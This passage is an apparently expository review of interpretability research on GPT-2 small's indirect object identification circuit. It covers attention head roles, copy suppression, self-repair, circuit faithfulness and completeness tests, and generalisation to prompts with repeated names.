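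The token signal must come mostly from outside the detectors. The vector at S2 begins as a code for "John", so the S-inhibition heads could copy the name directly from it. A model that only avoided the most recent name, a rule the behaviour left open, could also copy the name at S2 and lower attention to it, without detecting that the name had occurred before. A signal for the position of S1, however, requires a match between S2 and S1. The position signal is therefore the strongest evidence that GPT-2 small detects the repetition, although it had no counterpart in the rules drawn from the model's behaviour.

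The evidence for these roles comes from attention patterns and from interventions on the heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues list several checks on the weights that they omitted for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they did not check whether the weights that determine attention respond specifically to identical tokens, or whether the weights that determine what a head copies transmit position codes. For the induction heads, they did not repeat the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues did on smaller models. They also had not worked out how an induction head's output comes to act as a pointer, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2.

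### What the position signal encodes

"Position" could mean an absolute place (such as the fourth token of the text), a distance (such as six tokens before S2), or a role (such as the second of two names). Wang and colleagues left open which of these applies, and called this one of the most interesting questions remaining from their work.

The researchers first patched in S-inhibition output from sentences with longer prefixes. The extra words moved both mentions of John to later places but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before patching. This is good evidence against absolute position, and the researchers expected most of the signal to be the relative position of S1 and S2. But a longer prefix also preserves other relations, including the order of the two names. In the example sentence, S1 is six tokens before S2 if John is the second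 name and eight tokens before it if John is the first. Within a template, distance and order always change together, so the test doesn't show which of them the model uses.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool as in the audit of IOI failures, to decompose the output of the attention layers that contain the induction heads into features. In layer 5, removing any one of three features clearly lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens that had earlier appeared next to "and", which suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

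They tested the idea with ordinary patching so that the result would not depend on the features. At S2, they replaced the output of attention layers 5 and 6 with output from sentences that had other names, extra text at the start and more text between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zero is the result of deleting the output. They then used output from sentences that differed from the original only in having "alongside" in place of "and". The model kept only 43%, even though the names, their order and the distance between them were unchanged.

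The first result is hard to explain if the signal is based on distance, and the second is hard to explain if the signal is general information about which name came first. Some of the remaining 43% may be an artefact of the scale, because any normal output is likely to do less damage than no output, even if it carries no useful signal. Some may also be information about order that doesn't depend on "and", so that word may not be the only thing that matters.

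The induction heads attend to the token after S1, which suggests why "and" could be important. In Wang and colleagues' templates, that token is "and" when the repeated name comes first and a verb such as "went" or "had" when it comes second. An induction head that copies information about this token to S2 therefore also records which of the two names was repeated. Copying the next token, as induction heads normally do, would be enough to produce a pointer without a separate calculation of distance. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it directly.

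### Finding the position signal in the model's vectors

If the signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, a single number could encode it. That number might be a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the residual stream, which researchers call a direction. An experimenter can then patch this sum without changing the rest of the vector.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) searched for such a direction in GPT-2 small in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and showed how the search can mislead. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has a chosen effect on the answer. The two sentences used in each patch had the same giver but the opposite order of names. A successful patch would make the model respond as if the order had changed, and so rank the wrong name above the right one.

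They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the inside of layer 8's MLP, both at END and between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher one. The last column shows the reduction after removing the part of the direction that can't affect later steps. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect the name mover heads' queries.

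| Place | Whole vector patched | Trained direction patched | Direction without its inert part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |

Although patching the MLP direction removes almost half the logit difference, as if it carried position information, patching the entire MLP slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part of it that has no influence on the output is removed. Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

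If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch reproduces the answer for 5 without changing the third number, which normally carries it. Instead, it uses the variation in the first number to push the second away from zero, where it always stays in ordinary operation. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small works in roughly the same way. The researchers could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

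The direction in the residual stream passes the tests that the MLP direction fails. Removing its inert part changes little, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. It is also similar to a direction that the researchers derived separately by calculating which change at END would most shift the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.03. Patching the trained direction led the model to predict the wrong name on 74.8% of prompts. Together with the six-dataset experiment, this is strong evidence that the model uses position as a variable in its computation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the search method and treats name position as a yes-or-no variable, which it looks for at seven places in GPT-2.

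### Editing position and name separately

Finding a single direction for position does not show whether the model also stores the name in a separable form. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) represented each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names. For each value of an attribute, they averaged a head's vector over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change the order encoded for one sentence, they subtracted the old order's vector from the head's vector and added the new order's.

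They compared these edits with full patches from a sentence in which the attribute really was different. The model gave the same answer under both in over 80% of cases at every stage of the circuit they examined. This is weak evidence for the edits of the subject's name, because making no edit often gave the same agreement, but the edits of position are more informative.

The same vectors helped explain how the pointer takes effect. Wang and colleagues had studied the name mover heads' queries and assumed that the keys at the IO position contained little task-specific information. But a query that encodes a position can steer attention only if the keys also encode positions. Makelov and colleagues broke down the attention of name mover head 10.0 and found interactions between the position information in its queries and in its keys. They also found that this head's queries reduce its attention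 to both names, Mary as well as John, so it chooses between them almost entirely by position. Its information about position and about the subject's name comes from the S-inhibition heads. In the layer 9 name mover heads, the effects on the two names don't cancel out this way.

Sparse autoencoder features also suggest that the detectors differ more than their shared label implies. The duplicate token heads in the first layer had almost only features for the repeated name, while head 3.0 also had features for position. The induction heads had several kinds of position feature. If this is right, most of the position signal comes from head 3.0 and the induction heads. The original source test could not have shown this, because it patched all the detectors together. However, the feature labels only record which sentences activate a feature, so they are weaker evidence of a head's role than patching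 that head separately would be.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether position and name also occupy separate parts of the S-inhibition output. They wrote the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program with one variable for the subject's position and one for its name. The program predicts the logit difference using their fitted formula. They assigned each variable to a part of the four heads' output. If the assignment is right, replacing the part assigned to a variable with its value from another sentence should change GPT-2 small's logit difference as the program predicts.

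The favoured assignment to whole heads put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with a mean squared error of 2.45, and the name in head 8.10, with an error of 2.82. But head 7.9 alone fitted the name about as well as 8.10, with an error of 2.80. Assigning the variables to trained directions within the heads reduced the errors to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. The two signals therefore seem to overlap within individual heads and separate better along directions.

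A mean squared error of 2 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, nearly as large as the change of 1.54 that the formula predicts for inverting the name. The causal model predicts the same value for every prompt with the same combination of signals, but GPT-2 small's logit difference varies from prompt to prompt. In the original study, this variation was about 40% of the mean, or about 1.4 logits. If the benchmark's prompts vary as much, the trained directions may already be close to the best that a model with only these two variables can do. A more accurate prediction would have to include other differences between prompts, such as the names they contain.

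## How GPT-2 small outputs the other name

The S-inhibition heads leave a signal at END that counts against John, which the model must still turn into an answer. The candidate algorithm's last step is to output the remaining name, which implies that some part of the model copies "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. The scores alone don't show that such a part exists, because the logit difference rises by the same amount whether a part raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 or lowers the logit for "John" by 2. A total difference of 3.56 could also be the sum of larger contributions that partly cancel.

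### Name mover heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching with ABC sentences, which repeat no name, to find the heads that act directly on the answer. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour "Mary". Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference.

From the END position, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 59% of their attention on the IO position. The researchers hypothesised that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To test this, they compared how much attention a head gave to a name with how strongly its output raised that name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81.

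A correlation like this could depend on something peculiar to IOI sentences, so they also tested the heads' weights separately from their usual attention. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, computed what the head would output if it attended only to that position, and converted that output into logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 such cases in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

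The copy score doesn't depend on which name is correct, so a name mover head favours the correct name only if it attends more to that name than to the other. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a much smaller model, with one layer and one head, that could copy names but not choose between them. Trained on a version of the task with six possible names, it gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. The head attended to both names about equally, and each name raised its own logit.

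### Heads that lower the right answer

Like the name mover heads, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads. Their copy score is 98% when the sign of their output is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. The model's answers had not revealed that some of its heads lower the logit of the right name.

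Heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly reduce the logit difference, so by this measure GPT-2 small would do better on IOI without them. In one set of knockout experiments, the complete circuit had a logit difference of 2.62, which rose to 3.13 without head 11.10, to 3.27 without head 10.7, and to 4.07 without both.

The researchers guessed that these heads help the model hedge. Training penalises a language model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% when the model is right lowers the penalty by only 0.009. If the extra confidence is misplaced and p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the penalty grows by 2.3. A part that moderates confident predictions could therefore lower the total penalty over the whole training text, even though it makes the model somewhat worse at IOI.

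In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. If earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts predict a second "love", and the head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

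The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model predicts the token, the head attends more to an earlier copy of it than to any other token.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything else it does. They kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part of that response that lowered the model's prediction of the attended token. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. This result is much broader than the IOI study's because it covers general text rather than one sentence form.

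It also explains most of what was puzzling about IOI. The name mover heads predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. The head treats "Mary" just as it treats "love", but in this task the repeated word is correct. IOI prompts alone could not have revealed this, however many were used, because the right answer is a repetition in all of them.

The hedging guess remains open. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, as the guess predicts, whereas most other heads increase it. But they point out that this reduction may be a side effect, and that the head may have formed during training to correct naive copying by earlier layers.

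Copy suppression may also explain why removing both negative heads had more effect than the two separate removals combined. Removing one head at a time raised the logit difference by 0.51 and 0.65, a total of 1.16, but removing both raised it by 1.45. When only head 10.7 is removed, "Mary" reaches head 11.10 with a higher score, so head 11.10 suppresses it more and partly makes up for the missing head.

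### Backup name mover heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads write the answer.

When the researchers knocked out the name mover heads and repeated the path patching, other heads became the main contributors. They selected the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name mover heads. The cut-off for inclusion was an effect of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as name mover heads do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, 11.2 prefers S1, and 9.7 attends to S2. The knockout also changed the effects of the negative heads, and that of 10.7 even became positive.

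Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name mover heads on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise had preserved the answer, the team removed the name mover heads again but held the backup heads to their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

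Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the gap between what a head contributes directly and what the model loses when that head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Removing heads one at a time can therefore make an important head look minor.

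#### Why the answer survives

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of a middle attention layer during factual recall, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. So dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, but checking this would require retraining the model.

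McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in IOI to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name mover heads stop predicting "Mary". The backup heads also contribute, by attending more to a name when the name mover heads have not already copied it. Researchers only partly understand what the backup heads respond to. Removing the direction that encodes the prediction "Mary" from their input had little effect on most of them, so something else in the name mover heads' output must matter.

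Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the right token has a logit of 15, enlarging it by 2% adds 0.3, which makes up for most of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It is not the main cause of self-repair in IOI, where the backup heads kept about 80% of their increased effect when Gong and colleagues held the divisor fixed.

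Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" parts follow the same rule before and after an ablation, rather than switching on when another part fails. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Without the early part, the later one has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the total falls by 0.3 instead of 1, which looks like a repair.

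A full removal can't distinguish this from a switch, because it tests only one strength of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps, from its normal value through zero to its opposite. A switch would leave the later part's contribution flat up to some point and then move it suddenly, whereas a fixed response gives a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

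A negative slope means the later part offsets the signal. In four larger models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 tested directions had a slope reliably different from zero. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes.

This account fits the results of Gong and colleagues better than their own description of the backup heads as "dormant" does. These heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew as the experimenters removed more name mover heads. But three of the ten heads did not follow the line, so a fixed response is probably not the whole explanation. The account also doesn't explain why training produces parts that offset one another.

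Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative answer, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer receives a rough version of the answer and adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to move a name, and the earliest one to detect that a name is needed usually moves it. If an experimenter removes that head, the name is still needed, so a later head moves it. In support, they report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads begin to do so in IOI sentences when given the input that the name mover heads normally receive. On this view, "backup" describes only the role these heads play in the IOI task. The hypothesis doesn't cover every type of head, since Rushing and Nanda's impression is that induction heads and previous token heads do not undergo self-repair.

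### Testing the circuit for missing parts

Redundancy makes a circuit harder to validate. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and gets the answer right if either one works. A researcher who finds only C1 can run it alone and see perfect performance, even though C1 is only half of what the model uses.

Wang and colleagues therefore required a circuit to be complete as well as faithful. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads in the circuit, they defined two scores:

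faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness score = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

A good circuit behaves like the full model both when the two are intact (a small faithfulness gap) and when any set of components K is removed from both (a small incompleteness score). Suppose C1 and C2 each give a logit difference of 3, as the full model does. The faithfulness gap for C1 is then zero. If K is all of C1, the full model still scores 3 because it has C2, but the circuit scores 0. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, which shows that C1 leaves out C2.

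The IOI circuit has 26 heads: three name mover heads, two negative and eight backup name mover heads, four S-inhibition heads, four induction heads, three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads. Run alone, it had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's 3.56. (The 2.62 in the knockout experiments is a lower figure for the same circuit, so only differences within each set of results are comparable.)

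The researchers could not test all of the about 67 million possible sets K, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch large. They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative heads, the backup heads and the less regular detectors.

| Test | 13-head circuit | 26-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
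| Faithfulness gap | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Incompleteness, random sets and whole classes | large | small |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | about as large as for 26 heads | up to 3.09 |

The simpler of the two circuits is more faithful. Leaving out the negative heads raises its score and leaving out the backup heads lowers it, so the omissions may partly cancel. A researcher who relied on faithfulness would have chosen the simpler circuit and missed the two unexpected findings, the negative heads and the backup heads.

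The larger circuit passes the easier completeness tests but fails the hardest one, with an incompleteness score of 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, which matches the 87% recovered only by coincidence. Removing some sets of heads therefore has very different effects on the model and the circuit. The sets that the search found are hard to interpret. One contained two name mover heads, two induction heads and a previous token head. The published circuit explains well how the intact model performs the task on average, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do when some sets of heads are removed.

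Their remaining criterion is minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing that head would then have a visible effect. Every head passed, but some barely did, with effects of about 1% of the original logit difference.

Later work has narrowed the gap between the circuit and the full model when the name mover heads are removed. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their importance grew after this removal. Their ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They then removed the name mover heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared how far performance fell in each. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the eight published backups, and 0.24 with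 the eight heads their method selected.

A cruder method, which picked heads with large effects after the removal, reached an incompleteness score of 0.18. But removing those heads also disturbed the model on unrelated text, which suggests that they were generally important rather than backups for the name mover heads. Adding the wrong parts can therefore also produce a low incompleteness score. The experiment also covers only one set K, not the mixed sets from the greedy search.

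### What the MLPs do

The published circuit consists of 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all 12 MLPs running when they tested it, so the 87% result is for the heads and MLPs together.

In separate experiments, they knocked out each MLP in turn. Only removing the first had a large effect: the model then scored the wrong name above the right one. The first MLP may matter because later heads read names in the form it gives them. The copy score was computed from vectors after this MLP, and McDougall and colleagues also treat its output as the model's working representation of a token. If so, removing it would stop the heads from recognising the names at all, and the large effect would be little evidence of a role specific to IOI.

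Each of the other eleven MLPs looked unimportant, but knocking them all out lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs may back one another up, as the name mover heads and backup heads do, or removing so many MLPs may push the residual stream so far from its normal state that the heads no longer work. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers left the role of the MLPs to future work.

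### The same task in other models

Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. A small set of heads again acted directly on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested a more complex mechanism.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, carried out the full analysis on GPT-2 medium. The model preferred the right name on all 1,000 of their prompts. They found every type of head from the smaller model's circuit, but negative head 19.1 had a different effect. It attends only to S2, so it lowers the logit of "John" and helps the right answer. It was the most important head for the logit difference. GPT-2 medium therefore produces the right name partly by lowering the wrong one, which could not have been determined from either model's outputs alone.

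GPT-2 medium also seems to have ordinary copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues searched its weights for the pattern they had found in head 10.7, and the two clearest matches were among the three heads that worked most strongly against the right answer in IOI. They also found weaker examples in Pythia, a family of models trained without dropout.

Components that partly undo the work of earlier ones are common in newer models, but they don't always take this form. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, even without ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its negative heads.

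Evidence on whether the full IOI circuit recurs in much larger models is less direct. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) argues that circuits stay consistent as models train and grow, while *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which includes IOI among its tasks, emphasizes how a model is built. In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so heads are less independent than in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues tested their method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, but only on induction, so their results don't show that those models have backup name mover heads.

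Parts of the circuit can also serve other tasks. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium descriptions of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. The model has to find the repeated object and copy a word, much as in IOI. Of the 32 heads among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both, though this figure depends on the threshold for importance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites the result as evidence that reuse can occur, but cautions against assuming it occurs in other settings.

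The main difference was in how the model chose what to copy. In the colour task, other heads brought information about the requested object to the end of the prompt, while the S-inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and gave no useful guidance. GPT-2 medium answered correctly only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this circuit work more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as the IOI analysis predicted, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads alone.

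## Sentences in which both names are repeated

If GPT-2 small answered by ruling out every name that occurs twice, it would have no name left to give when a sentence repeats both. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences after analysing the circuit, adding a short, unrelated sentence about the recipient, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, but the right answer is still "Mary".

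| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

With the extra mention, a logit difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times on ordinary prompts. GPT-2 small still does clearly better than a model with no basis for choosing, which would have a difference near zero and prefer the wrong name about half the time.

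A general drop in the logit difference could explain most of the errors, without a special group of prompts that mislead the model. On ordinary prompts, the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If its distribution is roughly normal and keeps that spread, lowering the mean from 3.55 to 1.23 would put about 19% of prompts below zero, compared with the observed 23.4%.

### What the control rules out

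The added sentence makes the prompt longer and separates the first mention of the names from the gift. Either change could lower the model's performance, whichever name the sentence repeats. The control prompts use the same templates but put John in the added sentence, so John occurs three times and Mary once. The model did slightly better on these than on ordinary prompts, so the drop must come from the extra mention of Mary, not from the added length or separation.

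The control doesn't show why mentioning Mary again is harmful. The added sentence repeats Mary's name, but it also makes her the subject of the sentence just before the gift. A prompt such as "John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to" would separate the two explanations, because it mentions Mary only once but in the same place. Wang and colleagues report no such test. They did notice that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", also attend to the second "Mary". This fits the repetition explanation, but they did not work out the rest of the mechanism.

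### What the test could have shown before the search

Wang and colleagues present these prompts as an application of what they learned from the circuit, but they admit that someone could have found the prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. That person would only need to suspect that repetition matters, which the ordinary prompts already give reason to suspect.

If the test had come first, it would have separated the three rules that fit every ordinary prompt. "Output the name that occurs once" gives no answer when both names occur twice. "Avoid the subject of the last clause" and "avoid the most recent name" both give "Mary", so a model following either rule should score about 3.55, as before. The measured 1.23 lies between these predictions, so none of the three rules fully describes the model. Before looking inside the model, the researchers could have concluded that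 repetition strongly affects the answer and that something else also favours the recipient. They would not have learned that the model passes on information about the repetition mainly as a position, or that some heads lower the score of the right name.

Other changes to the prompts are also evidence against the short rule. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured the accuracy of GPT-2 small and two much larger models on several versions of the task. One version repeats both names by adding a remark such as "Mary was talking on the phone". Another has three people, two of whom give something to the third, as in "When Ann, Tom and Lee went to the store, Tom and Ann gave a drink to".

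| Prompts | Name that occurs once | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, recipient named first | right answer | 98.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Ordinary, subject named first | right answer | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Both names repeated | none | 68.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Three people | right answer | 60.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

GPT-2 small is often right when the rule gives no answer, and it often fails on the three-person prompts, where the rule works perfectly. One possible, untested explanation for those failures is that the position signal distinguishes the first name of a pair from the second and has no obvious equivalent for three names. The two larger models are almost always right when both names repeat, so they can't be relying on the rule alone either.

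### Why the circuit alone outscores the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) asked whether the published circuit still explains GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the recipient twice and their TripleIO prompts three times, while the subject still occurs twice. They compared the full model with the circuit run alone.

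| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's scores on TripleIO also rule out a looser version of the rule, in which the model drops whichever name occurs most often. In TripleIO the recipient's name occurs most often, yet the model still scores it above the other name on average.

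GPT-2 small scores much higher on DoubleIO (2.118) than on Wang and colleagues' prompts (1.23), although both sets add one mention of the recipient. (The TripleIO score is close to 1.23 only by coincidence.) The order of the names may explain part of the difference. Nainani and colleagues report scores from 0.93 to 2.83 for different orders, with higher scores when the recipient comes first, and they trace the effect to head 2.2, one of the two previous token heads. Wang and colleagues' printed example names the subject first, and a set with many such prompts would score lower. But the two sets also differ in wording, so order may not be the whole explanation.

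The circuit's scores are more surprising, because on TripleIO it scores more than twice as high as the full model despite containing only some of the model's parts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit on its own. They called the effect S2 hacking, and it also occurs on DoubleIO prompts.

1. The published circuit includes each head only at certain positions. Its duplicate token and induction heads belong to it only at S2, the second "John". At every other position, the experimenter replaces their output with an average.
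2. In the full model, head 3.0 can detect both repetitions, by attending from the second "John" to the first and from the second "Mary" to the first. In the isolated circuit only its output at the second "John" survives, so only John can count as repeated.
3. The same restriction applies to induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which add to the signal at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary".
4. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition head 8.6 normally receives information about two repeated names. In the isolated circuit it receives information about only one, so its output counts against John alone.
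5. The name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name, much as they do in an ordinary sentence.

The experimenter removes the conflicting information before the circuit runs, which makes a hard prompt ordinary again, so nothing in the network exploits a loophole, despite the name. Removing it beforehand explains why the circuit's score stays near 3 on all three kinds of prompt, while the model's falls by about two thirds.

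The conflict in the full model also helps explain why its score falls without reaching zero. If the signals against John and Mary were equally strong, they would roughly cancel. We can estimate their balance from Wang and colleagues' fitted formula, which gives 3.30 when the whole S-inhibition signal counts against John and −3.30 when it counts against Mary. A mixture of 69% and 31% would give the 1.23 they measured, and a mixture of 82% and 18% would give the DoubleIO score. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the signals average and ignores that the name mover heads now have more than one "Mary" to copy.

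S2 hacking would be easy to miss if the model did well on the changed prompts. If GPT-2 small had scored 3.2 on TripleIO, the circuit's 3.174 would have looked like nearly perfect generalisation, even though the circuit would have had no way to detect that Mary's name was repeated. Even on DoubleIO, the circuit's score differs from the model's by only 0.60, not much more than the 0.46 gap Wang and colleagues found on ordinary prompts.

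### The same heads with different inputs

To explain how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths that the knockout had removed. For DoubleIO, they added ten connections (edges) from the second "Mary" to the circuit, two for each of the three duplicate token heads and two for each of the two previous token heads. For TripleIO, they added ten more from the third "Mary". They also tried connecting other tokens, but the circuit matched the model most closely when it included exactly the tokens where a name recurs.

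The new circuits need no additional heads. The original circuit's 110 edges make up 92% of the 120 edges in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the 130 in the TripleIO circuit. These percentages are weaker evidence of reuse than they seem, because they partly follow from the method. The researchers built each new circuit by adding to the old one, so it had to contain all 26 original heads and every original edge. A better test is how closely the extended circuits match the model.

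| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

On TripleIO, the extension reduces the gap from 1.95 to 0.25, which is good evidence that the missing paths caused most of the mismatch. On DoubleIO, the improvement is small. The original circuit scores 0.60 too high and the extended one 0.50 too low, so the model must also use something that the extended circuit leaves out.

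It isn't surprising that the same heads respond to Mary's repetition, since a transformer applies each head at every position with the same weights, and the duplicate token heads respond even to repeated random tokens. The original circuit doesn't include these heads at the second "Mary" because Wang and colleagues selected the circuit's positions using sentences in which only the subject is repeated.

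Rai and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each version of the task, so that overlap was not built into their method. In GPT-2 small, any two of the circuits for ordinary, repeated-name and three-person prompts shared 52% to 57% of the edges found in either one. This is much lower than 92%, but circuits found on separate halves of the same set of prompts shared only 58%. The circuits for different versions are therefore almost as similar as two circuits for the same version. Random circuits of this size would share about 3%.

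They also tested whether a circuit found on one version of the prompts explains the model's behaviour on another. The full model scores 1 and the baseline with the circuit removed scores 0. When they measured each edge by ablating it directly, the ordinary circuit scored 0.95 on repeated-name prompts and the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.92. A faster method based on gradients gave lower scores, 0.61 for the ordinary circuit and 0.56 for the repeated-name circuit.

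Their contrast prompts limit what these scores can show about S2 hacking, because they replace only the second "John" with a new name and leave Mary repeated in both the original and the contrast. The search is therefore unlikely to include parts that respond only to Mary's repetition, and the agreement mainly concerns how the model handles John's. In Llama-3.1-8B, under the same kind of contrast, the ordinary circuit scored only 0.83 on repeated-name prompts, while the circuit found for those prompts scored 0.98. Good answers from a larger model therefore don't guarantee that its ordinary IOI circuit explains them.

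Two circuits can also share heads but send them different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. Their method starts from a head's attention to one token and looks for a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. It then repeats the search for the heads that supplied those contributions.

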